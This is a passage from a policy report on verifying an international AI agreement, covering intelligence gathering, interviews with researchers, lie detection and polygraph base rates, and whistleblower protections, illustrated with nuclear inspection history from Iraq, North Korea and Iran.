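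A sudden stop in publication can also reveal secret research. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, Flerov searched foreign journals in the university library to see how other physicists had responded. He found no response, and saw that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. He was right, and American physicists had agreed in 1940 to withhold such papers. Soviet spies had been reporting on British plans for a bomb since the autumn of 1941, so Moscow did not depend on his deduction.

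Flerov's inference was strong because a group of prominent physicists had all abandoned the most exciting subject in their field at the same time. One physicist's silence would have been much weaker evidence, since many American physicists had left their universities to work on radar. The British project used similar evidence to look for a German bomb. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist on the project, recalled in his memoir *Bird of Passage* (1985) studying the lists of university lectures in a German physics journal. Most of the country's physicists were still in their usual places and teaching their usual subjects, which suggested that Germany had no crash programme.

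An AI agreement would make Flerov's method harder to use, because publishing banned research would be a violation, and law-abiding specialists would stop writing about those subjects at the same time as violators. Some companies also publish little already. Analysts would learn more from people who stopped writing about permitted subjects too, or who disappeared from conferences and teaching lists. Peierls's method would still work, and it requires no access to anyone's messages.

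### The record on secret weapons programmes

Intelligence services have searched for secret weapons work for decades, and they have made serious errors, both missing real programmes and reporting ones that did not exist. Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and reported no violation. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. According to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study for the US Air Force, the American target list contained two nuclear sites when the bombing began. UN inspectors later found more than twenty.

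One reason for the failure was that Iraq had used calutrons, machines that separate types of uranium with magnets. The United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way, then largely abandoned the method as inefficient, and Western analysts were not looking for it. A project that took an unfashionable approach to AI might escape notice for the same reason, especially if analysts searched mainly for people and equipment suited to today's language models.

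In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies made the opposite error. Their joint estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. It found a few old chemical munitions but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

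The mistake arose partly because Iraq had been buying high-strength aluminium tubes that had two possible uses. Most American agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Experts at the US Energy Department thought they were for artillery rockets, and the Survey Group's findings supported the experts' view. Iraq had also raised suspicion by destroying weapons without keeping proper records and by obstructing inspectors. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to believe he might still be armed. An AI company could also behave suspiciously without hiding banned research, for example because it wants to protect its trade secrets.

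The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), by a British committee under Lord Butler, reported that later checks had cast doubt on a high proportion of Britain's human sources on Iraq. It also found signs that analysts who remembered underestimating Iraq before 1991 had overcorrected. They tended towards the worst case, and their caveats disappeared as the judgements became accepted wisdom. The two errors about Iraq are thus partly connected. If an intelligence service missed a covert AI project, its next few reports would probably be too alarming.

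American agencies have also misjudged nuclear programmes outside Iraq. In *Misestimation* (2014), Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount reviewed the agencies' estimates and found that they overestimated some countries' progress and underestimated others'. In mid-1949, for example, American analysts thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably appear in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The analysts knew that a Soviet project existed but misjudged its speed. A similar error about AI could be as serious as missing a project altogether, because governments would think they had years to respond.

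Intelligence services have also had successes. American and British services penetrated the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology, and in October 2003 a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was diverted and searched because of their information. Libya gave up its nuclear programme two months later. By then, however, the network had been selling for well over a decade. The overall public record may also be misleading, because services keep many successes secret and nobody can count the projects they never discovered.

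### Why AI research is harder to see than nuclear work

A nuclear weapons programme needs reactors or enrichment plants to obtain its uranium or plutonium. These facilities are large and use unusual equipment that many governments control. The plants also shed microscopic particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth years later. Scher identifies chips and data centres as the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. Its other inputs are people, electricity and computer files, none of which is unusual.

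Lawful and unlawful work also look more alike in AI than in nuclear technology. Uranium enriched to 90% is hard to explain as fuel for an ordinary power station. But an engineer can use the same chips and much of the same code to train a permitted medical model or to test a banned training method. The work may be illegal because of one idea, described in a few lines of a notebook.

Biological weapons research is a closer comparison, because states can also hide it inside civilian institutes and it does not need huge plants. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in such a programme after signing the treaty that banned it. Western governments suspected this but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. AI research could involve far fewer people.

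Some features of AI work do help investigators. Most specialists are easy to identify, and they do nearly all their work on computers. Scher notes that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, which leaves a paper trail. A foreign intelligence service that broke into a project's network might copy years of these records without sending anyone into the country. Stolen files could not reveal as much about a nuclear programme's stock of uranium. A careful project would protect its network, but it would have to do so for as long as it lasted.

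### What the draft agreement would permit

Article X of the draft agreement requires each party to check compliance using its national technical means (satellites, signals collection and other remote sensing). Parties must not interfere with each other's technical means or impede them through deliberate concealment. Scher and colleagues borrowed this language from the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. Later treaties, including New START in 2010, contain similar rules.

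The rules were easier to apply to missiles than to AI. A superpower could comply by not interfering with the other side's satellites and not covering its own missile silos with screens. AI companies, however, routinely encrypt their files and messages to keep out thieves and competitors, and the draft does not explain when encryption would count as deliberate concealment. The two superpowers had a similar dispute in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union encrypted radio data from its missile tests. Their 1979 arms control treaty banned such encryption only where it impeded verification, and they continued to argue about which encryption the ban covered. A workable AI agreement would probably need a list of permitted security measures.

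The draft would not make all spying acceptable either. Parties must use their technical means in keeping with "generally recognized principles of international law", which do not clearly settle how far peacetime espionage may go. Human sources fall outside the usual meaning of national technical means, so a state could arrest a foreign agent without obviously breaking the non-interference rule. It is less clear whether the state could also block a foreign service that had hacked into a laboratory. Wasil and colleagues define national technical means more broadly, as any method that requires the suspected country to grant little or no access, including financial intelligence and whistleblowers. A treaty that adopted their definition without further explanation would bar parties from interfering with activities that most states treat as crimes.

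The United States and China would each use their existing intelligence services in their independent verification efforts. A division of the Technical Body would receive intelligence from the parties, combine it with declarations and inspection results, and coordinate the parties' monitoring. The Technical Body would not have its own spy service. Scher and colleagues think an international service with the necessary capability would be unprecedented, and also unnecessary because states would already have strong reasons to watch for superintelligence projects. Parties are encouraged, but not required, to help detect dangerous AI work in countries that have not joined.

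This arrangement gives most of the intelligence capability to the United States and China, the two states with the most to hide. Smaller members would depend heavily on what those two chose to tell them. If both governments chose to overlook a violation, perhaps because each was committing one, the Technical Body would have few independent ways to discover it.

### Sharing evidence without exposing sources

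An intelligence service that shares a secret report risks revealing how it got the information. If only four people attended a meeting, an accurate account of it may identify the source. But if the service withholds the details, it is asking other governments to accept an accusation on trust.

The IAEA has dealt with this problem for decades. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had done so several times. The United States then supplied satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea appeared to be hiding nuclear waste, and the IAEA's governing board saw the photographs in a closed meeting in February 1993. The board demanded access to the sites. North Korea refused, and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

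The evidence was persuasive partly because the photographs agreed with the IAEA's own measurements. A satellite photograph is also relatively safe to show, because other governments already know the satellite exists. An AI project might leave nothing to photograph, and the best evidence might be a stolen document or one person's testimony.

Iran was such a case. From 2005 the United States and other countries gave the IAEA documents that described past work on nuclear weapons. Some suppliers did not let the IAEA give Iran copies, and the IAEA complained in its reports that this made detailed discussion with Iran harder. Iran called the documents forgeries. By 2011 more than ten countries had contributed information, and the IAEA judged the material credible overall after comparing it with its own findings. In its final assessment, in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated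 weapons effort until the end of 2003, twelve years earlier. If checking compliance with an AI agreement took that long, the conclusion would come too late to serve as a warning.

Outsiders sometimes have good reason to demand original documents. Early in 2003 the IAEA obtained documents that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. Its staff soon found errors in names and dates, and in March its director told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The Agency could not have discovered this from a summary alone.

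A service may also decide not to share what it knows in time. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that intelligence agencies would add a valuable layer of defence to an AI agreement. They cite the discovery of a secret Syrian reactor as an example of agencies helping the IAEA, though that help came late. The intelligence was good, but the states that held it preferred to act on their own. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, and the United States briefed the IAEA only in April 2008, after Syria had cleared the site.

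An intelligence service can protect its sources by passing on only a lead, such as the name of a building or company, and letting inspectors gather fresh evidence that they can show to everyone. Scher and colleagues also mention the third-party rule, under which nobody may pass on shared intelligence without permission from the service that supplied it.

Their draft seems to conflict with that rule. Article X requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If an American service reported a suspected project in China, the Technical Body would have to hand the report to the Chinese government, and a British report about either country would also go to that country's government. The article also requires the Technical Body to protect state secrets, but it does not explain how to reconcile the two duties. Services that foresaw the problem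 would submit vague reports or none. The drafters could fix this by letting the Technical Body withhold intelligence about a party from that party, at least until inspectors have reached the site, though both governments might then complain of secret accusations.

### How well it might work

Published judgements are mostly favourable, but they are about different things. Scher ranks methods for detecting covert projects by priority, with whistleblowers first, intelligence on known targets second and the search for unknown targets third. He based this order on an informal weighing of costs and benefits.

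Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, gave human intelligence and financial intelligence their top feasibility rating, "High", and estimated that states could put human intelligence in place in less than a year. Their category of human intelligence includes whistleblowers and official interviews as well as spies. "High" means only that they knew of no major technological obstacle. They assumed political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and had low confidence in most of their estimates. The rating suggests that services could start quickly, but it doesn't measure what share of hidden projects they would find.

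*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats national intelligence as one of six layers of verification. It lists as advantages that intelligence gathering has precedents and that a state may be able to use it without anyone's cooperation. The drawbacks it lists are that this layer is more adversarial, that third parties would find the results harder to verify, and that its effectiveness is unclear. The paper also claims that any of the six layers, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own, which is hard to reconcile with unclear effectiveness. That claim also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and a team developing a new algorithm might need a few dozen chips.

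The size of the hidden project explains much of the difference between optimistic and pessimistic judgements. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence community to notice most large efforts with many researchers and chips, but are less confident about small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten did not estimate how small a facility signals intelligence could find, and acknowledge that agencies may have undisclosed abilities. Only two of the eight proposals they compared include signals intelligence, and only two include financial intelligence.

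Governments could replace some of this guesswork with tests. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team tries to evade a set of checks and another tries to catch it. A government could set up a small research group on a harmless AI problem, give it a modest budget and a cover story, and see whether its own intelligence service found it within a year. Finding the group would be easier at home than in a foreign country, so a failure would be more informative than a success.

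## Interviewing researchers and officials

Officials can also interview specialists about their work. An interview costs less than an intelligence operation and leaves no secret source to protect. Scher counts interviews among the methods that would be straightforward to introduce, and ranks them fourth of eight for detecting covert projects. But people doing banned research have strong reasons to lie, and those working for a covert state project may have a government's help in lying.

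### Where the right to interview comes from

A government cannot normally summon foreign citizens in their own country and question them about their work. The agreement would have to create that right, and arms control treaties offer two partial models.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit chemical plants, and the Verification Annex explicitly allows them to interview staff. Representatives of the host state must be present. Inspectors may ask only for information that the inspection requires, and the host can object to a question as irrelevant. If the inspectors insist, they put the question to the host state in writing, so the government may answer in the employee's place. The right to interview also applies only to the plant being inspected, so inspectors can't use it to question a chemist who has moved to another job.

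The other model is the Additional Protocol, an optional extension of nuclear inspections that the IAEA's board approved in 1997. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for Article IX because inspectors looking for undeclared nuclear material may interview operators. The precedent is weak because the Protocol's list of permitted activities covers observation, sampling, measurement and records, but includes no explicit right to question scientists, and the host's representatives may accompany the inspectors. The IAEA has had to rely largely on cooperation, which Iran, for one, has refused.

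Article IX of the draft agreement goes further because it covers people wherever they now work. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, the Technical Body would coordinate them, and the researcher's home state could oversee them. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an international agency conduct the interviews and does not mention oversight by the home state. Neither version requires researchers to attend or answer questions. Neither mentions interviews with government officials, though the list of measures is open-ended and Scher's later paper adds such interviews.

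### Preparing and conducting an interview

Officials would take most of the names from the register and add people identified through other evidence. Choosing some of the adjacent researchers at random would broaden coverage and help conceal whom officials suspect. If they questioned only suspects, every invitation would amount to an accusation, and the managers of a covert project would learn whom the authorities had noticed. Routine interviews also give an insider who wants to report a violation an innocent reason to spend two hours with inspectors.

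Government officials may know that a project exists without understanding its algorithms. Someone who approves a research ministry's budget or connects large buildings to the power grid would be worth interviewing. Such people often hold unrelated secrets, so they may have lawful reasons to refuse to answer, and interviewers could infer little from a refusal.

The interviewing team would need someone who understands training methods well enough to notice when an account makes no technical sense, and someone who knows how to question people. Before the meeting, they would collect whatever records they could. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations keep auditable records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and give inspectors selected ones on request. The most useful questions concern matters that leave such records:

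| Subject | Questions | Evidence to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Time | What have you worked on since the last interview, and when did each project start and end? | Payroll, leave and travel records; dates of code changes |
| Colleagues | Who worked with you, who assigned the work and who has left the team? | The colleagues' own interviews; meeting notes; employment records |
| Computing | Which chips did you use, for how long, and what did the experiments produce? | Logs of computing jobs; rental bills; the results |

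Interviewers should press for dates, because a researcher who describes a forbidden method in detail may have learned it legally before the ban.

Suppose a researcher at a medical company says she spent the spring training a model to read X-rays, using eight H100s. Eight chips provide 17,280 chip-hours in 90 days (8 × 24 × 90). If the experiments she describes would take about 3,000, the interviewers should ask what the chips were doing for the other 14,000. She might reply that most of the runs failed, that a colleague shared the chips or that they stood idle. The interviewers can check each answer against the logs and with the colleague.

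Interviewers should question members of a team on the same day, in separate rooms, so that the members cannot compare notes between interviews. Honest colleagues will disagree about small things because people forget. Interviewers should worry more if team members disagree about who ran the main experiment, or if they all describe it in identical phrases.

### Who else is in the room

Article IX allows the home state to oversee an interview "to ensure no misconduct". Misconduct is a realistic fear because foreign interviewers could threaten a researcher, try to recruit them as a spy, or use questions about compliance to extract trade secrets. An American company, for example, would not want Chinese officials to be alone with the engineer who designed its best model.

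An official observer could prevent all of this, but would also hear every answer. If the researcher works on a covert state project, the observer represents the government that is hiding it. Such a researcher will probably give the answers the government wants, and one who was thinking of reporting the project will keep quiet.

How much a government observer reduces an interviewee's candour depends on who is breaking the rules. When a company or an independent group is defying its own government, that government also wants to find the violation, and its observer does less harm. But interviewers do not know in advance who the violator might be. A rule that always admits an observer fails when the government itself is the violator, which is the case other governments fear most.

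The drafters could try to protect the researcher without letting the home state listen. An observer might watch through a soundproof window, or the researcher might bring a lawyer from a neutral country. The Technical Body might keep a sealed recording that a judge could open if the researcher complained of misconduct. Each idea has flaws. For example, researchers might doubt that a sealed recording would stay sealed.

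### Private interviews in Iraq

Inspectors tried private interviews in Iraq in the months before the invasion of March 2003. UN Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, gave them about as strong a right to interview people as any agreement is likely to provide. They could interview Iraqi officials and others inside or outside the country, and they alone would decide whether Iraqi observers attended. The IAEA handled nuclear questions, while the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

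The resolution bound the Iraqi government, but the scientists could still decline, and at first they all did. By 28 January UNMOVIC had requested private interviews with 16 people and held none, according to a joint press statement with the IAEA (2003). One man came to the appointed hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted on a witness. That month Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) records that three people who had refused changed their minds just before the next round of talks in Baghdad. Others then demanded tape recorders, and about three weeks passed before the next private interview. Fox News' *Iraqi Scientist Interviewed Privately* explained that UNMOVIC rejected the recorders because it believed scientists would be less candid if their government could review what they said.

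Blix gave newer figures to the Security Council on 7 March, in a speech that the Acronym Institute's *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7* (2003) reproduces. The final count comes from the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003):

| Date in 2003 | Private interviews UNMOVIC had requested | Accepted or held |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 16 | 0 |
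| Late February | 28 | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| Withdrawal in mid-March | 54 | 14 |

UNMOVIC obtained 26% of the interviews it asked for. Seven of the first ten took place in the week before Blix's speech, when an invasion looked close. Its legal right to hold interviews had not changed since November, so the pressure on Iraq probably explains the increase.

Scientists probably refused private interviews because they feared their own government. Without a witness or a tape, a scientist could not prove afterwards that he had revealed nothing. Because private interviews were optional, choosing one could also look disloyal. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by making private interviews compulsory for everyone selected, so that attending one would not be a sign of disloyalty.

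The IAEA was more flexible than UNMOVIC about terms. On 25 January one of its teams flew north to interview a man in private, and when he declined, the team questioned him in front of an Iraqi official (IAEA, 2003). The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) says that the Agency interviewed 17 people of its choosing. The interviewees first insisted on an observer, then agreed to come alone if the conversation was taped. Only two accepted a private, untaped interview.

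Even so, most of these interviews significantly helped the IAEA understand what Iraq could still do. Iraq had supplied a list of 430 key technical staff and where they worked. The IAEA combined this list with interviews of centrifuge experts and established that fewer than a third of the old centrifuge group still worked at the company that had succeeded it. Interviews also helped the IAEA assess the aluminium tubes that most American agencies thought were for centrifuges. Engineers' accounts were consistent with design documents, purchase records and the minutes of committees that had repeatedly changed the specifications, and the IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. Witnesses whose government is listening can still provide useful technical information if investigators can check their answers against documents.

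UNMOVIC's main questions were harder to answer. Iraq said that it had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 but lacked documents to prove it, so the people who had done the work were the best remaining source of evidence. Iraq's first list of personnel omitted people whom it had named in earlier declarations. It eventually provided 31 lists, five of which named experts who had handled or destroyed prohibited materials. Some of these experts had destroyed anthrax, but the inspectors left Iraq before interviewing them. Blix told the Council that a government that could name so many of the participants surely still had records of the quantities they had destroyed.

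In June 2003, Blix warned that Iraq's totalitarian regime had cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews, according to the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003). The Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles, so scientists who had denied that any existed were right, but they had no way to make other governments believe them. A state that is complying with an AI agreement therefore has its own reason to accept private interviews, because its researchers' denials will be more credible if none of its officials are listening.

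Both organisations wanted to hold interviews outside Iraq. The IAEA had settled the terms, including guarantees of asylum, but the inspections ended before it could use them. It did interview three Iraqi exiles in other countries. Exiles can talk more freely, but they may exaggerate what they know. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected to the United States, published a book about his leading role in the bomb programme. A former colleague then published a rebuttal that listed many embellishments, according to Peake's (2004) review of another Iraqi scientist's memoir, *The Bomb in My Garden*.

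### What Mahdi Obeidi concealed

Mahdi Obeidi, who wrote that memoir, ran Iraq's programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges until 1991. That year his superior, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein, ordered him to keep the plans and the most important parts. Obeidi buried them in his garden in Baghdad. IAEA inspectors interviewed him over the years, most recently in 2002, and he told them nothing about what he had buried. In June 2003 the CIA (2003) announced that he had handed over the documents and components, which he described as a complete template for rebuilding the programme.

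Peake writes that Obeidi lied to inspectors as instructed and felt safe enough to reveal his secret only after foreign troops had occupied Baghdad. A few days after American troops took the city, he approached a journalist outside the Palestine Hotel. The journalist recalled in Mother Jones (2005) that Obeidi carried a printout of a pre-war newspaper story that named him among the scientists the US government very much wanted to interview. Obeidi said the occupation authorities at first handled his offer badly. He spent a short time under arrest before going to the United States with his family.

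The inspectors had therefore identified the right man and questioned him. His last interview took place when IAEA interviewees were generally still insisting on having an Iraqi observer present. A private interview might not have helped much, because his family would still have had to live in Baghdad. An interview abroad, with his family there and asylum on offer, would have had a better chance, but someone would still have had to persuade him to leave.

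The case is limited evidence against interviews. The buried parts were left over from a programme that had ended twelve years earlier, and an active one would have involved more people and equipment for inspectors to ask about. The CIA also had a motive to stress how well Iraq could hide things, since American searchers had not found the weapons their government had described. But David Kay, a former inspector who was then advising the CIA, told CNN that normal inspections could not have found the cache, which is a fair point (The Washington Times, 2003). An algorithmic secret may be even harder to find, because keeping it doesn't require hiding a physical object like the barrel Obeidi used.

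### How well interviewers detect lies

People are poor at telling from a conversation whether someone is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined results from 206 documents in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. The people judging were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. Professionals such as police officers did no better than students.

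Most of these studies used short recordings of strangers telling lies that hardly mattered to them. An interviewer with two hours, technical knowledge and a file of records should do better, mainly because of the records. Nervousness is poor evidence of lying, since an innocent researcher may well be nervous in front of foreign officials. In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), Timothy Luke argued that small samples and selective publication had probably exaggerated the value of many supposed signs of lying.

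Some newer results are better. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who judged statements only by how detailed they were reached accuracies of 59% to 79%. That rule might mislead interviewers here, because honest researchers protecting a trade secret also leave out details. Software has not solved the problem either. In a 2024 study by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues, a language model that judged written statements about people's weekend plans was right about two-thirds of the time.

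Interviewers can do considerably better when they already hold evidence. In a method called the strategic use of evidence, they first ask for an open-ended account, then ask specific questions that cover the evidence without revealing it, and disclose it only at the end. Innocent people tend to mention the incriminating fact because they see no reason to hide it, while guilty people tend to avoid or deny it. An interviewer with a rental bill for 64 chips would ask about all the researcher's computing before showing the bill.

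Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested the method in Sweden in 2006 with 82 police trainees, each of whom questioned one mock suspect about a staged theft. Trainees who had learned the method judged 85% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56% for those who had not. But every interviewer in the experiment had relevant evidence, while people interviewing staff on a covert state project would often have none to hold back. Those staff could also rehearse for months, whereas the mock suspects had little time to prepare.

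UN inspectors have similarly used records to challenge a whole government's claims, without needing to judge whether any individual looked honest. Iraq had denied for years that it had ever run an offensive biological weapons programme. Inspectors learned from suppliers that it had imported tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for culturing bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, but the amount was many times what its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted the programme.

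### Polygraphs

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning. The examiner compares reactions to relevant questions with reactions to other questions, on the theory that lying about something serious causes a stronger response, but fear or anger can cause the same response. Scher includes polygraphs and other lie detection among his eight methods for finding covert projects. He notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph examinations for all their staff, although scientists have not established that the examinations are reliable for screening. He suggests research into better techniques, and argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

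How useful a weak signal is depends on how many innocent people produce it. The US National Research Council worked through an example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than the Council thought likely in real screening. The agency can choose how strong a reaction counts as a failure:

- If it sets the threshold low enough to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 loyal employees fail as well. Only one in 200 of those who fail is a spy.
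- If it sets the threshold high enough to spare most loyal employees, about 40 of them fail. But only 2 spies fail with them, and the other 8 pass.

The same reasoning applies to a register of 5,000 specialists. Let b be the base rate, s the share of violators who fail the test and f the share of innocent people who fail it. The share of those failing who are really violators is then s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)). In the Council's example, s is 80% and f about 16% at the low threshold, while at the high one s is 20% and f about 0.4%. For three possible numbers of violators, the results are:

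| Violators among 5,000 | Low threshold: violators and innocent people who fail | Share who are violators | High threshold: violators and innocent people who fail | Share who are violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 and 799 | 0.5% | 1 and 20 | 5% |
| 50 | 40 and 792 | 5% | 10 and 20 | 34% |
| 500 | 400 and 720 | 36% | 100 and 18 | 85% |

A polygraph might therefore be a defensible way to choose whom to investigate further if violations were common. If they are rare, as an agreement would aim to ensure, the low threshold puts about 800 innocent people under suspicion to catch four violators. Testing only people whom other evidence already implicates would raise the base rate and improve the results. The Council found that, in people who had not trained to beat them, tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth well above chance, though far from perfectly. It concluded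 that polygraphs were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

In 2019, William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed later studies and concluded that the quality of the research had changed little and that the Council's conclusions still stood. Passing the test can also create false confidence. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph examinations while spying for Moscow.

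### How much an answer is worth

A convincing denial should barely change officials' suspicion of a researcher. Suppose that 1% of the specialists on the register are violators and that interviewers are as accurate at judging honesty as the people in Bond and DePaulo's review. They would believe 53% of the violators and 61% of the innocent. A researcher they believed would still have about a 0.9% chance of being a violator, compared with 1% before the interview, so officials would be wrong to record that person as cleared.

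A denial is more useful when it contains facts that someone can check. Suppose a researcher's account of a year's work matches the computing logs, the payroll and the accounts of three colleagues whom officials questioned separately. If the account were false, several people would have had to tell the same lie and someone would have had to falsify the records to match. A well-run covert project might manage that for a while, but it would have to keep the story consistent in every later interview, including those with former staff, who would have less reason to protect it.

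An inconsistency is more informative, though it rarely proves a violation. People misremember dates, and they lie to hide a second job, an affair or a mistake that might get them fired. Interviewers should give the researcher a chance to explain and then test the explanation. In the X-ray example, the 14,000 unexplained chip-hours would be worth investigating even if the researcher seemed calm, and checking the logs might clear her within a day.

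## Running a whistleblower programme

A whistleblower can volunteer facts that an interviewer would not think to ask about. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could start quickly because they need no new technology. But they say it is unclear how well the programmes would work, since that depends on how many people a violator has to involve and how loyal those people are.

Article X of the draft agreement sets out whistleblower protections in some detail. Scher and colleagues included them partly because neither the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor its inspection rules protect informants from retaliation by their own governments.

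### Who may report, and about what

Article X covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with material information. It also covers relatives and close associates who help a whistleblower or are at risk because of the report. This breadth helps because people outside a research team often know part of what it is doing. Baker and colleagues list builders, guards, chip suppliers, and finance and legal staff, as well as the researchers, among those who would know about an undeclared AI data centre.

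Banned research could involve far fewer people. Six people testing a new algorithm on rented chips would need no builders or guards, so most of the people who could report them would be the six themselves.

Each of those six has broken the law. Article X forbids "civil or criminal actions" in retaliation for a report, but leaves unclear whether a researcher who reports a banned project can still be prosecuted for having worked on it. Competition authorities have dealt with the same problem in price-fixing cartels. In 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first company that confessed before an investigation started, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. A similar rule for AI would let some guilty people go free, but it would also give everyone on a covert project a reason to fear that a colleague will report it first.

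Whistleblowers may report violations that have happened or are planned. They may also report other activities that pose "a serious risk of human extinction", even if no rule forbids them. They must act in good faith and their information must be credible, but an honest person could lose protection under these conditions. The line between controlled and banned research can move, so a junior engineer may report a project that turns out to be lawful, and officials may then decide that the information was not credible. Under European law, whistleblowers need only have had reasonable grounds to believe the information when they reported it, and their motive is irrelevant. That is a better test, because a report made out of jealousy can still be accurate.

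Article X also protects only people who inform the coalition or a member government. Many insiders complain to a manager first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, has reported that about three-quarters of the insiders it rewarded had raised their concerns internally. The US Supreme Court found a similar gap in the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation. It held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the act's retaliation rules did not protect an employee who had reported only inside his company. The drafters of Article X could avoid this gap by covering internal reports as well.

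### What the law offers AI workers in late 2026

AI companies have already pressured staff to stay silent. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The law would have given him little protection, because most American whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct and the dangers that worried him were legal. Article X would make such contracts unenforceable against anyone reporting under the agreement.

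Some protections for AI workers now exist, and others are under discussion:

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who handle safety risks | Danger of a catastrophe; breaches of the law itself | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, with the 2019 whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and others with a connection through work | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer, national authorities, EU bodies; the public in limited cases | In force for AI since August 2026 |
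| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former staff and contractors of AI companies | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, specific dangers to the public | Employer, federal authorities, Congress | Pending |
| Article X | Anyone with material information | Breaches of the agreement; risks of extinction | The coalition or a member government | Draft only |

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models may not qualify. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the level that the draft agreement would prohibit. Sayidali and colleagues criticise its threshold for reporting a danger, which is a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but an employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself without meeting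 that threshold. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

In the European Union, an employer that punishes someone for anything after they make a protected report must prove that it had another reason. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language. But the AI Act does not apply to research and development before a product reaches the market, or to systems built only for military or national security purposes. A whistleblower might therefore report a secret training experiment that had not breached the Act.

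The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have relied on this standard for decades. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending. In late September Grassley had tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block.

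In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not agreed on that bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Bills not passed by the time this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

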